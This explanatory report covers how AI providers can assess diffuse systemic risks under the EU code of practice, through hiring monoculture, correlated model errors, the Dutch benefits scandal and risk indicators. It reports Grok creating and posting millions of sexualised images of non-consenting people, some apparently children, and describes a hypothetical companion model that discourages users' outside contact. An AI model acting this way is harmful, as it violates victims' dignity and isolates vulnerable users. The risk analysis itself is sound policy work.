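Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of the same million qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, all five will reject the same person with probability 0.1⁵, or 10 people on average. If they all use one model that makes the same errors, all five will reject the same 100,000 people. An auditor would find a 10% error rate in both cases, whether they tested one employer's tool or averaged the results from all five.

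| How the errors overlap | Wrongly rejected by each employer | Wrongly rejected by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100,000 | 10 |
| A fifth of each employer's errors fall on the same people | 100,000 | About 20,000 |
| Complete overlap | 100,000 | 100,000 |

In the middle row, all five tools wrongly reject the same 20,000 people, and their other errors are scattered. Almost nobody else is rejected by all five, so the number of people shut out is close to 20,000. The provider therefore needs to estimate how much the tools' errors overlap as well as the error rate.

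The example so far shows exclusion but not discrimination. Suppose that a third of the applicants are over 45, and that the shared model wrongly rejects 12% of them and 9% of the others. The average is still 10%. The model accepts 88% of the older group and 91% of the younger one, a ratio of 0.97. US regulators usually become concerned when this ratio falls below 0.8, so every employer would pass that test. Yet all five employers reject the same 40,000 qualified people over 45, and 10,000 of them would have been accepted if the model's error rate were the same for both groups. The scenario should use both the 100,000 total exclusions and the 10,000 caused by age bias as endpoints, because removing the bias would still leave 90,000 people shut out.

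### Where the idea comes from

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop if all the plants are alike. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that an algorithmic monoculture can do damage even without an unexpected shock.

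In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The firm that hires second takes the best candidate left on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the algorithm's next choice without a second opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, but the two firms would hire better people overall if both kept their recruiters.

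Their theorem is about the quality of the people hired, and they mention applicants locked out of the market as a separate concern. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to total welfare. A small total loss can still fall heavily on a few people.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned to the applicants. They introduced the term outcome homogenisation for the extent to which the same individuals or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker. Their measure divides the observed rate of failure everywhere by the rate that independent decisions would produce:

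homogenisation = share of people whom everyone rejects ÷ product of the separate rejection rates

A result of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. With the five employers and one shared model, the result is 0.1 ÷ 0.00001, or 10,000.

They also tested whether shared components cause homogenisation. Sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people more often. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it. Training only a simple final layer on top of an unchanged model produced more homogeneous outcomes than adjusting the model itself. A provider therefore can't work out how much its customers' failures overlap from a customer list alone, because two companies may adapt its model in very different ways.

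### Different models, similar mistakes

Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

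Later studies found that models also tend to make the same mistakes on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These figures overstate how alike the models are, because some correlation is unavoidable when a surprising event misleads every sensible forecaster.

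Adding more copies of one model helps even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

The link between accuracy and shared errors bears on whether this harm is specific to the most advanced models. In a hypothetical comparison, five older models each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants and share a fifth of those errors, so all five reject 20,000 of every million qualified applicants. Five newer models each wrongly reject only 5% but share four fifths of their errors, so all five reject 40,000, even though each model makes half as many errors as an older one. Kim and colleagues' results allow for such a change but do not show that it has happened, because the fall in errors could outweigh the rise in overlap.

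An employer might also ask several models and follow the majority. In the Colombian study, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. This suggests it would be better to send an application to a recruiter if any of several models accepts it. Recruiters would read more applications, including some from unqualified people, but fewer qualified people would be rejected before a recruiter saw their application.

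### What happens in hiring

Answers to exam questions are indirect evidence about job applications. Kim and colleagues therefore also had 20 models rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs, and simulated employers that interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers each picked a quarter of applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so the 20% may not all be error.

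In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) also looked for discrimination. They gave pairs of short candidate profiles for jobs in 76 occupations to ten models from different companies, and changed the name and graduation date on one profile to suggest a different race, gender or age. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. If each model's result were an independent coin toss, about 1% of candidates would be excluded.

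Post-training, the stage of development that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, raised the share of candidates the models excluded from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from better judgement. The finished models gave more weight to skills and experience, so they agreed more often about who was the weaker candidate. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older applicants. The finished models excluded 20.1% of candidates over 40 and 14.5% of younger ones. This gap is better evidence of discrimination than the overall 17.3%, because both groups had the same skills and experience. The profiles were much simpler than real CVs, and all the models were small enough to run on one chip, so the exact percentages may not apply to the most advanced models.

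The best evidence from real applicants concerns an older technology. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The records came from pymetrics, a company that assessed applicants through online games. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got a negative recommendation for all four. If every position had independently rejected the average 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, also more than chance would produce.

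Part of the reason is that pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor result could count against someone for most of a year. The data do not show whether the rejected applicants were qualified. Applying more widely helps less than people might expect. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

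For a baseline, the same researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Some of those companies discriminated, but the number of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. A scenario writer can therefore start by assuming that companies decide independently, although the two datasets cover different jobs and countries.

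The pymetrics records also show how an average can hide discrimination. Across all positions, the company recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the US test. But 10.6% of the individual positions failed the test for Black applicants.

The scenario's 10% error rate is an assumption, but mistakes of this kind are plausible. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that many models could not consistently choose the better-qualified candidate from their CVs.

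### Does a shared model put more people out of work?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that it does not. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. Even if firms share an algorithm, a candidate rejected by one can be hired by another, because once the first firm hires its favourite, the second has to choose someone else. They also point out that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct.

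This is a good reason not to present the 100,000 as additional unemployment. They are qualified people whom these five employers turned away, and other applicants will have taken the jobs. Kim and colleagues found that applicants hired in a market with one shared model got jobs they liked better, because they had more offers to choose from.

How long the same people go without work also matters. Suppose the 100 candidates compete again every year for five years. If each year's outcome is independent, any one person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing out every time. If the same algorithm ranks them in the same order each year, the same ten people miss out every time. In practice, companies update their models and applicants gain experience, so the ranking would change somewhat, but a long gap in someone's employment history may also lower their next score. A useful additional endpoint is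 therefore the number of qualified people still without an offer after a year of applying.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

People can't turn to another tax authority the way they can sometimes turn to another employer. Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead officials to demand a whole year's benefit back, and many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

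From 2013, a self-learning risk model scored applications, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality discriminatory. Officials could not see why an application had received a high score.

The model did not create the all-or-nothing repayment rule, and some of the worst cases began when officials decided to investigate every family that used a particular childcare agency. Removing the model would have changed who came under suspicion, but most of the financial ruin would probably have been avoided without the all-or-nothing rule. General-purpose AI played no part, though a government could easily use it for the same task today.

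A provider that looked only at the model's output would have rated the harm as minor, because the output was just a suggestion that someone look at a file. The harm became severe because of what officials, lawmakers and judges did next. The scandal also shows why a scenario should not assume that human review reliably prevents harm. The reviewers did not know what they were looking for, and until 2019 the highest administrative court supported the strict rule, so appeals did little to help. In the hiring scenario, the writer should ask who would read a rejected bookkeeper's complaint and whether that person could change the result.

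### Sexualised images from Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot built into it, to edit photographs of other people to make them appear undressed or in bikinis. Most of the targets were women. Grok posted the results publicly, often below the original photograph. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

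Hacker and colleagues call this a "nearly perfect example" of a systemic risk that comes from combining a model with a platform. The model could edit a photograph in seconds, and the platform supplied the photographs, a way to request edits without leaving the page, and an audience that often included people who knew the victim. Apps that "undress" people already existed, so the baseline is above zero. But a user of such an app has to find it, upload a picture and post the result, while a user on X could do all of this with a one-line reply.

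Unlike the employers, these users knew what they were doing. The risk was still diffuse, because they acted separately and banning any one of them would have left almost all the harm in place. The companies controlled the effective barriers. The model's developer could make it refuse such requests, and the platform, which belonged to the same group, could stop publishing the results automatically or let people block edits of their photographs. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions.

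The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* uses AI-generated sexual images as its main example. It recommends that policymakers start by mapping the technical and organisational parts of the system that produces the harm. Such a map would have been useful here, since testing the model alone would not show that its images appeared below the victim's own post. The institute also wants companies that deploy AI to assess particular uses rather than systemic risks. Those who know most about each use would then assess it, but they would not discover the overlap between the five employers, because each employer would assess only its own tool.

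### Why rights resist a severity score

Several features of fundamental rights make it difficult for a provider to compare these cases by giving each a severity score from 1 to 10.

Under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a government can restrict privacy or freedom of expression if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate. For example, a hospital may have a good enough reason to put a camera in its medicine store. But no aim can justify torture or slavery. If a provider averaged the effects on all these rights into one score, a large benefit could appear to make up for something the law never permits.

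*Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) adopts a distinction between an interference with a right and a violation of it. An interference can be more or less serious, while a violation is usually a yes-or-no legal conclusion that the interference had no sufficient justification. A provider can assess how serious an interference would be but cannot settle in advance what a court would decide.

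Dignity has no natural unit either. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, note that harm to rights is often immaterial and that different groups perceive the same risk differently. For the images on X, one could count pictures, victims, views or days online. An image seen by 2 million strangers and one seen only by a teenager's classmates could rank differently depending on the count used, and none of these counts would reflect much of how the victims felt.

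It is therefore better to report severity as a short profile than as one number.

| Question | Hiring scenario | Images on X |
|---|---|---|
| Which rights are at stake? | Non-discrimination and access to work | Dignity, privacy and the rights of children |
| Could a good reason justify the interference? | Sometimes, if a requirement is necessary for the job | No plausible reason |
| How many people does it affect? | 100,000 shut out, 10,000 of them because of age bias | Every person shown, and others who stop posting photographs |
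| Can anyone reverse it? | Partly, although lost income and confidence may not return | Hardly, once people have copied the images |

The second row matters most for the decision that follows. An employer can defend a preference for recent software skills if the job requires them, and the provider then has to ask whether a fairer test would work equally well. No such defence exists for sexualised images of real people who have not consented.

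Ferrigno and colleagues recommend working through such questions by starting with a general use of AI and moving to more specific ones. "Hiring" is too general to assess, but "ranking CVs for bookkeeping jobs" is specific enough to ask which skills the job needs. Narrowing this to "ranking bookkeepers who graduated before 2000" makes the possible discrimination easier to see. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a single product, so the provider will have to choose which ones to examine in this detail.

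### A decision tree for platforms

Sekwenz and colleagues' toolkit, which appeared in September 2026, turns this sort of reasoning into a decision tree. It helps very large platforms and search engines with their risk assessments under the Digital Services Act, which independent auditors check. The assessor goes through these stages:

1. Check whether the Digital Services Act applies, and describe the context.
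2. Divide the platform into subsystems, such as recommendations, advertising and content moderation, and identify the people each one affects.
3. For each subsystem and group, identify the right at stake, the interference and any justification.
4. Assess how serious the interference is in law, how the affected people perceive it, and what it does to their well-being and finances.
5. Report the reasoning and show the results visually.

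Three of these ideas carry over well to models. The first is dividing the system into parts. For hiring, the parts would be the model, the screening tool, the employer's cut-off and the appeals process. The second is the toolkit's view that vulnerability depends on the situation. A 52-year-old bookkeeper with a good job is not especially vulnerable, but becomes so when looking for work in a market where every employer relies on the same model. The third is setting separate thresholds for people in vulnerable positions, so that a small average effect cannot hide a large effect on them.

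The toolkit needs two changes. A platform controls most of its own subsystems, but a model provider would have to mark some branches "unknown", such as those for hospitals that use its model through another company's app. More importantly, a tree that examines one company at a time will miss outcome homogenisation. After the fourth stage, the assessor should also ask whether other organisations make the same decision about the same people, and whether they would make the same mistakes.

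Sekwenz and colleagues developed the toolkit through three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts, using two invented platform users as test cases. This is a reasonable way to find confusing questions, but it is less likely to show what the experts failed to imagine.

### Asking affected people to write the scenarios

In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) used participatory scenario writing, asking people in the EU to write stories about how generative AI could harm the news. They recruited 52 news consumers, 52 content creators and 52 technology developers through an online survey platform. To get a mix of countries, they set quotas for low-, middle- and high-income member states.

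Each participant read a short introduction to what generative AI could and couldn't do, then wrote a story of about 300 words set five years in the future. The instructions asked for a time and place, characters with goals, and a plot that led to harm. Consumers wrote about a consumer, creators about a creator and developers about a developer, because people in a pilot study had struggled to imagine unfamiliar characters. Participants could write in their own language. They also suggested ways to prevent the harm and considered whether a duty to label AI content would change their story. Each participant earned £11, and those who wrote the best tenth of the stories received a £2 bonus.

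The researchers disabled pasting to discourage people from having a chatbot write the story. They then removed 20 off-topic stories and 17 that showed at least two signs of AI authorship, such as a very short writing time, leaving 119.

Many themes, including job losses and inaccurate news, came up in all three groups. Only the news consumers wrote about mental harm, exhaustion with the media and a loss of orientation. One of their characters gets so many conflicting accounts from different AI systems that he no longer knows what to believe. Only the developers raised hacking and loss of control. A provider that asked only its own engineers would therefore probably hear more about security than about what it is like to live with the technology.

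These differences are suggestive, but the groups were small. If one story in 40 mentioned a theme regardless of who wrote it, there would be a 12% chance that none of the 84 stories by creators and developers mentioned it. With dozens of themes, a few would seem specific to one group by chance. The writers were also mostly white and well educated, and the consumers' average age was 30, so the people most at risk from a change in the news may not have taken part.

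*My Future with My Chatbot* (2024) used a similar method with 106 people in the United States, who could write about good or bad effects of personal chatbots. The effects they expected varied with their background and their attitude to AI. This is a reason to recruit a wide range of writers, and it shows that the stories partly reflect opinions people already hold.

In *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) propose the method as an addition to systemic risk assessments, which they think rely too much on compliance and checklists. Their *Guidebook on Scenario-Based Sociotechnical Envisioning* says the method is meant to imagine possible outcomes, not to predict them. The number of stories about a harm therefore shows how readily people think of it and should not be used as its probability.

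For the hiring scenario, a provider could recruit people who have applied for at least 20 jobs in the past year, with extra places for those over 45, people returning from a career break and people with foreign qualifications. It should recruit through job centres and unions as well as online panels. The instructions could ask each person to write about a character who applies to five employers, and to say what each employer tells the character, what the character does next and who the character could complain to. The last two details matter because the Dutch parents knew their appeals were failing years before most politicians understood the problem.

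The writers can't see which model an employer uses, and they may blame AI for a rejection that had another cause, so the provider should treat their explanations as hypotheses. If several people describe five rejections within minutes of applying, the provider could run the same invented CVs through several tools built on its model, changing only the graduation date, and count how many applicants every tool rejects.

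## Estimating, checking and updating the scenarios

A finished scenario should help a provider decide whether to release a model and, later, whether to keep offering it in the same form. The provider estimates the harm, compares the estimate with a limit, and then watches for signs that the estimate was wrong. The Code has rules for each step, but they fit dangerous capabilities better than harm from ordinary use.

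### How precise an estimate has to be

Measure 3.4 of the European Commission's Code allows estimates in words, numbers or a mixture of the two, such as ordered categories with numerical boundaries. One of its examples is a matrix that combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high".

A matrix like this suits an attack better than a companion app with 50 million users, where the main uncertainty is the size of the harm. For the app, the provider could use a probability distribution and give the chance of exceeding each of several totals. It might estimate, for example, a 90% chance of more than 5,000 additional cases of depression, a 50% chance of more than 20,000 and a 10% chance of more than 80,000.

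Ordered categories are defensible when the evidence supports only an order of magnitude, but they need numerical boundaries. If "unlikely" means 1 to 10% and "high" means 10,000 to 100,000 people harmed, two risks in the same cell of the matrix can differ a hundredfold in expected harm, from 100 people to 10,000.

How precise a provider's estimate needs to be depends on the limit it sets. The estimates of votes lost to wrong chatbot answers ran from 940 to 168,000. If the limit were 500 lost votes, even the lowest estimate would exceed it, and more research would not change the decision. If the limit were 20,000, some estimates would fall below it and others above, so the provider would not have shown that the risk is acceptable and should try to narrow the range.

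Measure 3.4 has no exemption for risks that are hard to estimate, so a provider can't just write "cannot be estimated". Saying this about part of a scenario, such as whether a feedback loop will level off or keep growing, is defensible if the provider names the missing quantity, estimates the rest, and explains which data would fill the gap. But being unable to estimate a risk does not justify accepting it. A recital of the Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that the available data cannot yet fully assess, and Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that reflects uncertainty in the assessment.

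### Asking experts

Where data is missing, a provider can use expert elicitation, a structured way of turning experts' judgements into estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, a common version in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers.

The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than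 $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

The experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming nobody took additional measures against AI risks. It was 18% for concentration of power and 12.8% for false information. When the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the average estimate stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

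These figures summarise the experts' beliefs, and several things count against copying them into a scenario. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part, and people who volunteer to rate AI risks may be more worried than other experts. The raters also judged their own specialities. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues' own results were within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms. Forecasting tournaments produced far lower figures, 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030, but used stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

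An average can also hide disagreement. If 80 experts say 1% and 20 say 50%, the average is 10.8% but the median is 1%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, so a provider that runs its own survey should report the median and the spread as well as the average.

The scale caused further problems. A loss of $50 billion fell in a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", and experts rating false information may have pictured quite different harms. The researchers acknowledge that people may find the top of the scale easier to imagine for a security disaster than for gradual social change. Overreliance on AI, the risk closest to the companion app, ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth by severity.

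The figures also don't show how likely it is that at least one catastrophe will happen, which was not a question in the survey. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, that probability would be 85%. If they all depended on the same events, it would be 10%. Such cautions are easily lost. For example, a headline in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, presents the experts' estimate as a probability that the 18 risks "carry", though the text below it attributes the judgement to the experts.

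The survey is good evidence that a provider should consider these risks when it compiles its list. Narrower questions work better for the scenario, such as "Of 1,000 voters who receive the wrong postal deadline, how many will lose their vote?" Electoral officials may know more about this than AI researchers. Each expert could privately give a low, central and high estimate, read the others' reasons, and revise. Asking them a few questions with known answers would show whose ranges tend to be too narrow.

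Providers can also pool their forecasts. The Code requires them to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and they may draw on surveys and combined forecasts produced with other providers. For diffuse risks, pooling forecasts of how much their models will be used would help more. It would expose forecasts that can't all be right, such as three providers each expecting to handle half of a country's chatbot conversations next year. An independent body could collect the forecasts so that competitors would not see one another's plans.

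### Setting a limit that takes account of reach

Providers use risk tiers to decide whether a model's level of risk is acceptable. The tiers are defined mainly by what a model can do. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, a model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Defining tiers by capability makes sense for attacks, because one capable attacker may be enough to cause the harm.

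Capability tiers are a poor fit for diffuse risks because the harm may depend more on how many people use a model than on how capable it is. If the companion app grows from 5 million users to 50 million, the expected number of additional cases rises from 5,000 to 50,000, but the model's capabilities, and therefore its tier, stay the same. Even if a new version halved the risk per user, the expected number would still be 25,000 with 50 million users.

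Measure 4.1 allows a provider to use other acceptance criteria if the risk is not one of the four specified systemic risks and tiers do not suit it. The provider must justify these criteria and also show that its overall systemic risk is acceptable. The limits below are examples, not recommended values.

| Basis | Example of a limit | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | No more than 1 million people in the EU use the companion app for over two hours a day | Usage records | Heavy use is not always harmful |
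| Error rate | In every region, fewer than 1% of voting answers contain an error that could cost someone their vote | Regular tests with questions from each region | Test questions may differ from what voters ask |
| Concentration of use | No more than half of a region's hospitals rely on the model without a tested backup | Declarations from customers and app developers | The provider may not see indirect customers |
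| Overlap of errors | All five employers' tools wrongly reject fewer than 1% of qualified applicants | The same invented CVs, run through every tool | The tools' developers have to cooperate |

A provider can also start from the total harm it would accept and work out how safe the model must be for each user:

highest acceptable added risk per user = limit on total harm ÷ number of users

If the limit is 10,000 additional cases of depression, the app can add at most 0.2 percentage points to each user's risk when it has 5 million users, but only 0.02 points when it has 50 million. Compliance becomes harder to check as the app grows, because a trial would need about 19 million people in each group to reliably detect an increase of 0.02 points. The provider therefore also has to monitor earlier steps in the scenario.

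Choosing the 10,000 is a value judgement, and companies have little practice making such judgements openly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scored 12 companies' published frameworks, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition.

A provider may want to relax its limit because a competitor has released a riskier model. The AI Office told the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026 that they should use clauses allowing this only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

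### From a scenario to tests and indicators

An indicator is a quantity that a provider tracks to see whether a scenario is coming true. The companion app scenario has four steps, and each needs its own evidence. The review levels in the table are again only examples.

| Step | How to observe it | Level that triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Some users talk to the app for hours every night | Usage records | More than 3% of users average over two hours a day |
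| The model encourages them to rely on it instead of other people | Long simulated conversations before release, and a privacy-preserving check of real ones afterwards | The model discourages outside contact in more than one long conversation in 1,000 |
| They see less of friends and family | A voluntary survey of heavy and light users every three months | Heavy users' social contact falls by 10% more than light users' |
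| More of them become depressed | Research by outside scientists with access to health data | An increase that the scientists can distinguish from chance |

The first two indicators can change within days, but they are only loosely connected to harm. The last measures the harm itself but may take years to change. Watching all four also tests the scenario. For example, if heavy use doubled and social contact did not change, the provider would have to revise the third step.

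Measure 3.5 requires monitoring after release. Its examples of methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, regular talks with affected people and support for independent research. A provider that runs its own companion app has to monitor the model within it. If other companies run the apps, the provider will need agreements with them to share data. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on models, so the provider may not be the first to hear about a problem.

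CADE reports that, at the July meeting, the AI Office presented the analysis of real-world use as a complement to tests before release. For diffuse risks this analysis is necessary, because a test can measure how often a model gives a harmful answer but not how many people will ask the question.

Public tests offer little help with the second step in the table. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and applied them to 18 models, but only for the four specified risks. The researchers reworded each question and placed it in a simulated workplace or conversation. Safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted a model's worst answer to each question instead of the average. A provider testing a companion app should likewise report the worst conversations, since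 users at risk may be the ones who have them.

Review levels need to allow for chance. If a provider watches 20 independent indicators and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given month is 64%, and staff will soon ignore them. If an indicator has to exceed its review level two months in a row to raise an alarm, that chance falls to about 5%, provided the monthly fluctuations are independent. This delays the alarm by a month, which is reasonable for a slow loss of social contact but not for a wrong voting deadline two weeks before an election.

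The provider should also decide in advance what actions a review can lead to. Under Measure 4.2, if a risk is no longer acceptable, the provider must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, as necessary, and then reassess the risk. For the companion app, the provider could change how the model responds to lonely users or limit late-night use.

### Keeping the scenario up to date

Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to describe foreseeable conditions under which the provider's reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The review levels belong in that description because they give the AI Office something definite to check.

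OpenAI plans to decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. A separate rule covers changes in a model's use or in how OpenAI builds it into products, if they materially increase risk. Growth in a model's reach could therefore prompt an update, but only if someone has an indicator that tracks it.

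Old versions of a scenario are worth keeping because the safety margin has to account for how accurate similar assessments were in the past. Suppose a provider forecasts next year's use in 20 countries and gives a range for each that it expects to be right 80% of the time. About 16 of the results should fall within their ranges. If only nine do, the provider should widen its ranges for next year and be more cautious about releases that depend on them.

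### What providers have published about other risks

OpenAI's framework, which is the public summary of its safety framework under the Code, covers only the four specified risks. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The definition is not limited to such incidents, but it has no comparable figure for harm spread across millions of conversations.

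OpenAI describes its work on harmful manipulation as exploratory and sets no tiers for it, because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is sensible for many diffuse risks, but monitoring needs a level that triggers action, and OpenAI's public framework gives none for manipulation. The Code also requires tiers for manipulation, because it is one of the Code's four specified risks. The full framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office may be more specific.

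Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for a Californian AI safety law and other regulatory requirements, and published it shortly before the law took effect in January 2026. The announcement lists cyberattacks, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control, but not manipulation, discrimination or harm to mental health.

The companies do address other risks. Anthropic has a separate framework for a wider range of harms, and used it to identify where models that operate banking software might need more monitoring, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic's New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today's Models*. Anthropic also updates its usage policy and automated filters in response to how people use its models. But the published documents that link levels of risk to release decisions don't cover this work, so outsiders can't tell how much of such harm would be too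 much.

A provider might explain in its Model Report why it decided that discrimination, for example, was not a systemic risk of its model, but the public mostly sees only the system cards that companies publish with new models. In SaferAI's study, most of the 12 companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and their frameworks concentrated on predefined categories. The study scored written commitments, so actual practice may be better or worse.

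### A reviewer's checklist

Someone who has to judge a scenario can look for six common faults.

| Fault | Sign | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| No endpoint | The story ends with "trust erodes" or "society suffers" | Who suffers what harm, and how many people |
| No baseline | The writer blames the model for every bad outcome among its users | What the same people would have done without it |
| An attacker added only to make the story fit | Most of the harm remains when the reviewer removes the attacker | A version that starts from ordinary use |
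| Numbers without sources | Measured figures and guesses look the same | A source and a range for each figure |
| Nothing that could prove it wrong | Any future result would fit | A result that would make the writer change a particular step |
| No action for the provider | Every remedy is a task for governments or users | One change to the model or product, with its expected effect |

Writers can easily fail to notice that they have invented an attacker, because the scenario often reads better with one. A provider worried about wrong voting deadlines might write about a foreign government that plants false dates on websites. The provider's engineers would then learn to detect planted pages, but their tests would miss a model that repeated last year's date from a genuine page.

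Even a scenario with none of these faults may be "risk theatre", an assessment that looks thorough but never affects a decision. SaferAI's findings give this criticism some support. SaferAI found that companies often promised only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and concluded that the frameworks were more useful for companies' own learning than for holding them to account. Diffuse scenarios are especially vulnerable to this problem, because a provider that can choose among estimates differing by a factor of almost 180 can usually find one below its limit.

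The provider can reduce this temptation by setting the limit before it makes the estimate and having someone outside the product team check the assumptions. A reviewer can ask the provider to name one decision that a scenario changed. A scenario that shows a low risk may rightly change nothing, but if 50 scenarios over three years have not changed any test, feature or release date, the charge is probably fair.

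Disciplines that model the same risk can reach different conclusions that are all correct. In the hiring scenario, an economist might find that a shared model barely worsens the match between people and jobs. A lawyer might find a serious and unjustified interference with older applicants' rights, and a statistician might find that the same people are rejected everywhere. Averaging these results into "moderate" would hide what each had found.

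Specialists should agree on the affected group, the period and the baseline, and then report their results separately. If they still disagree, the provider should work out whether they disagree about facts or about what matters. More data can settle a disagreement about how many applicants all five employers reject, but not one about how much weight to give those people against a small gain for everyone else. Someone at the provider has to choose that weight and explain the choice.

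### What the AI Office is preparing

The most detailed recent guidance covers who should do this work, and there is no comparable official guide to writing the scenarios. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets Commitment 8 of the Code and includes a checklist. It distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A provider could apply this to each scenario by naming an owner who must act when an indicator reaches its review level, and a different person who checks the estimate.

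One may come out of a contract for help with sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use a technology. In May 2025, the Commission opened a €9 million tender for technical help with systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The tender had six parts, one for each of the four specified risks, one for sociotechnical risks, and one for software to test AI agents.

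Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped the AI Office prepare the Code, is doing the sociotechnical work with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. It includes a method for modelling these risks, tools for identifying and assessing them, a compliance toolkit, and regular monitoring reports.

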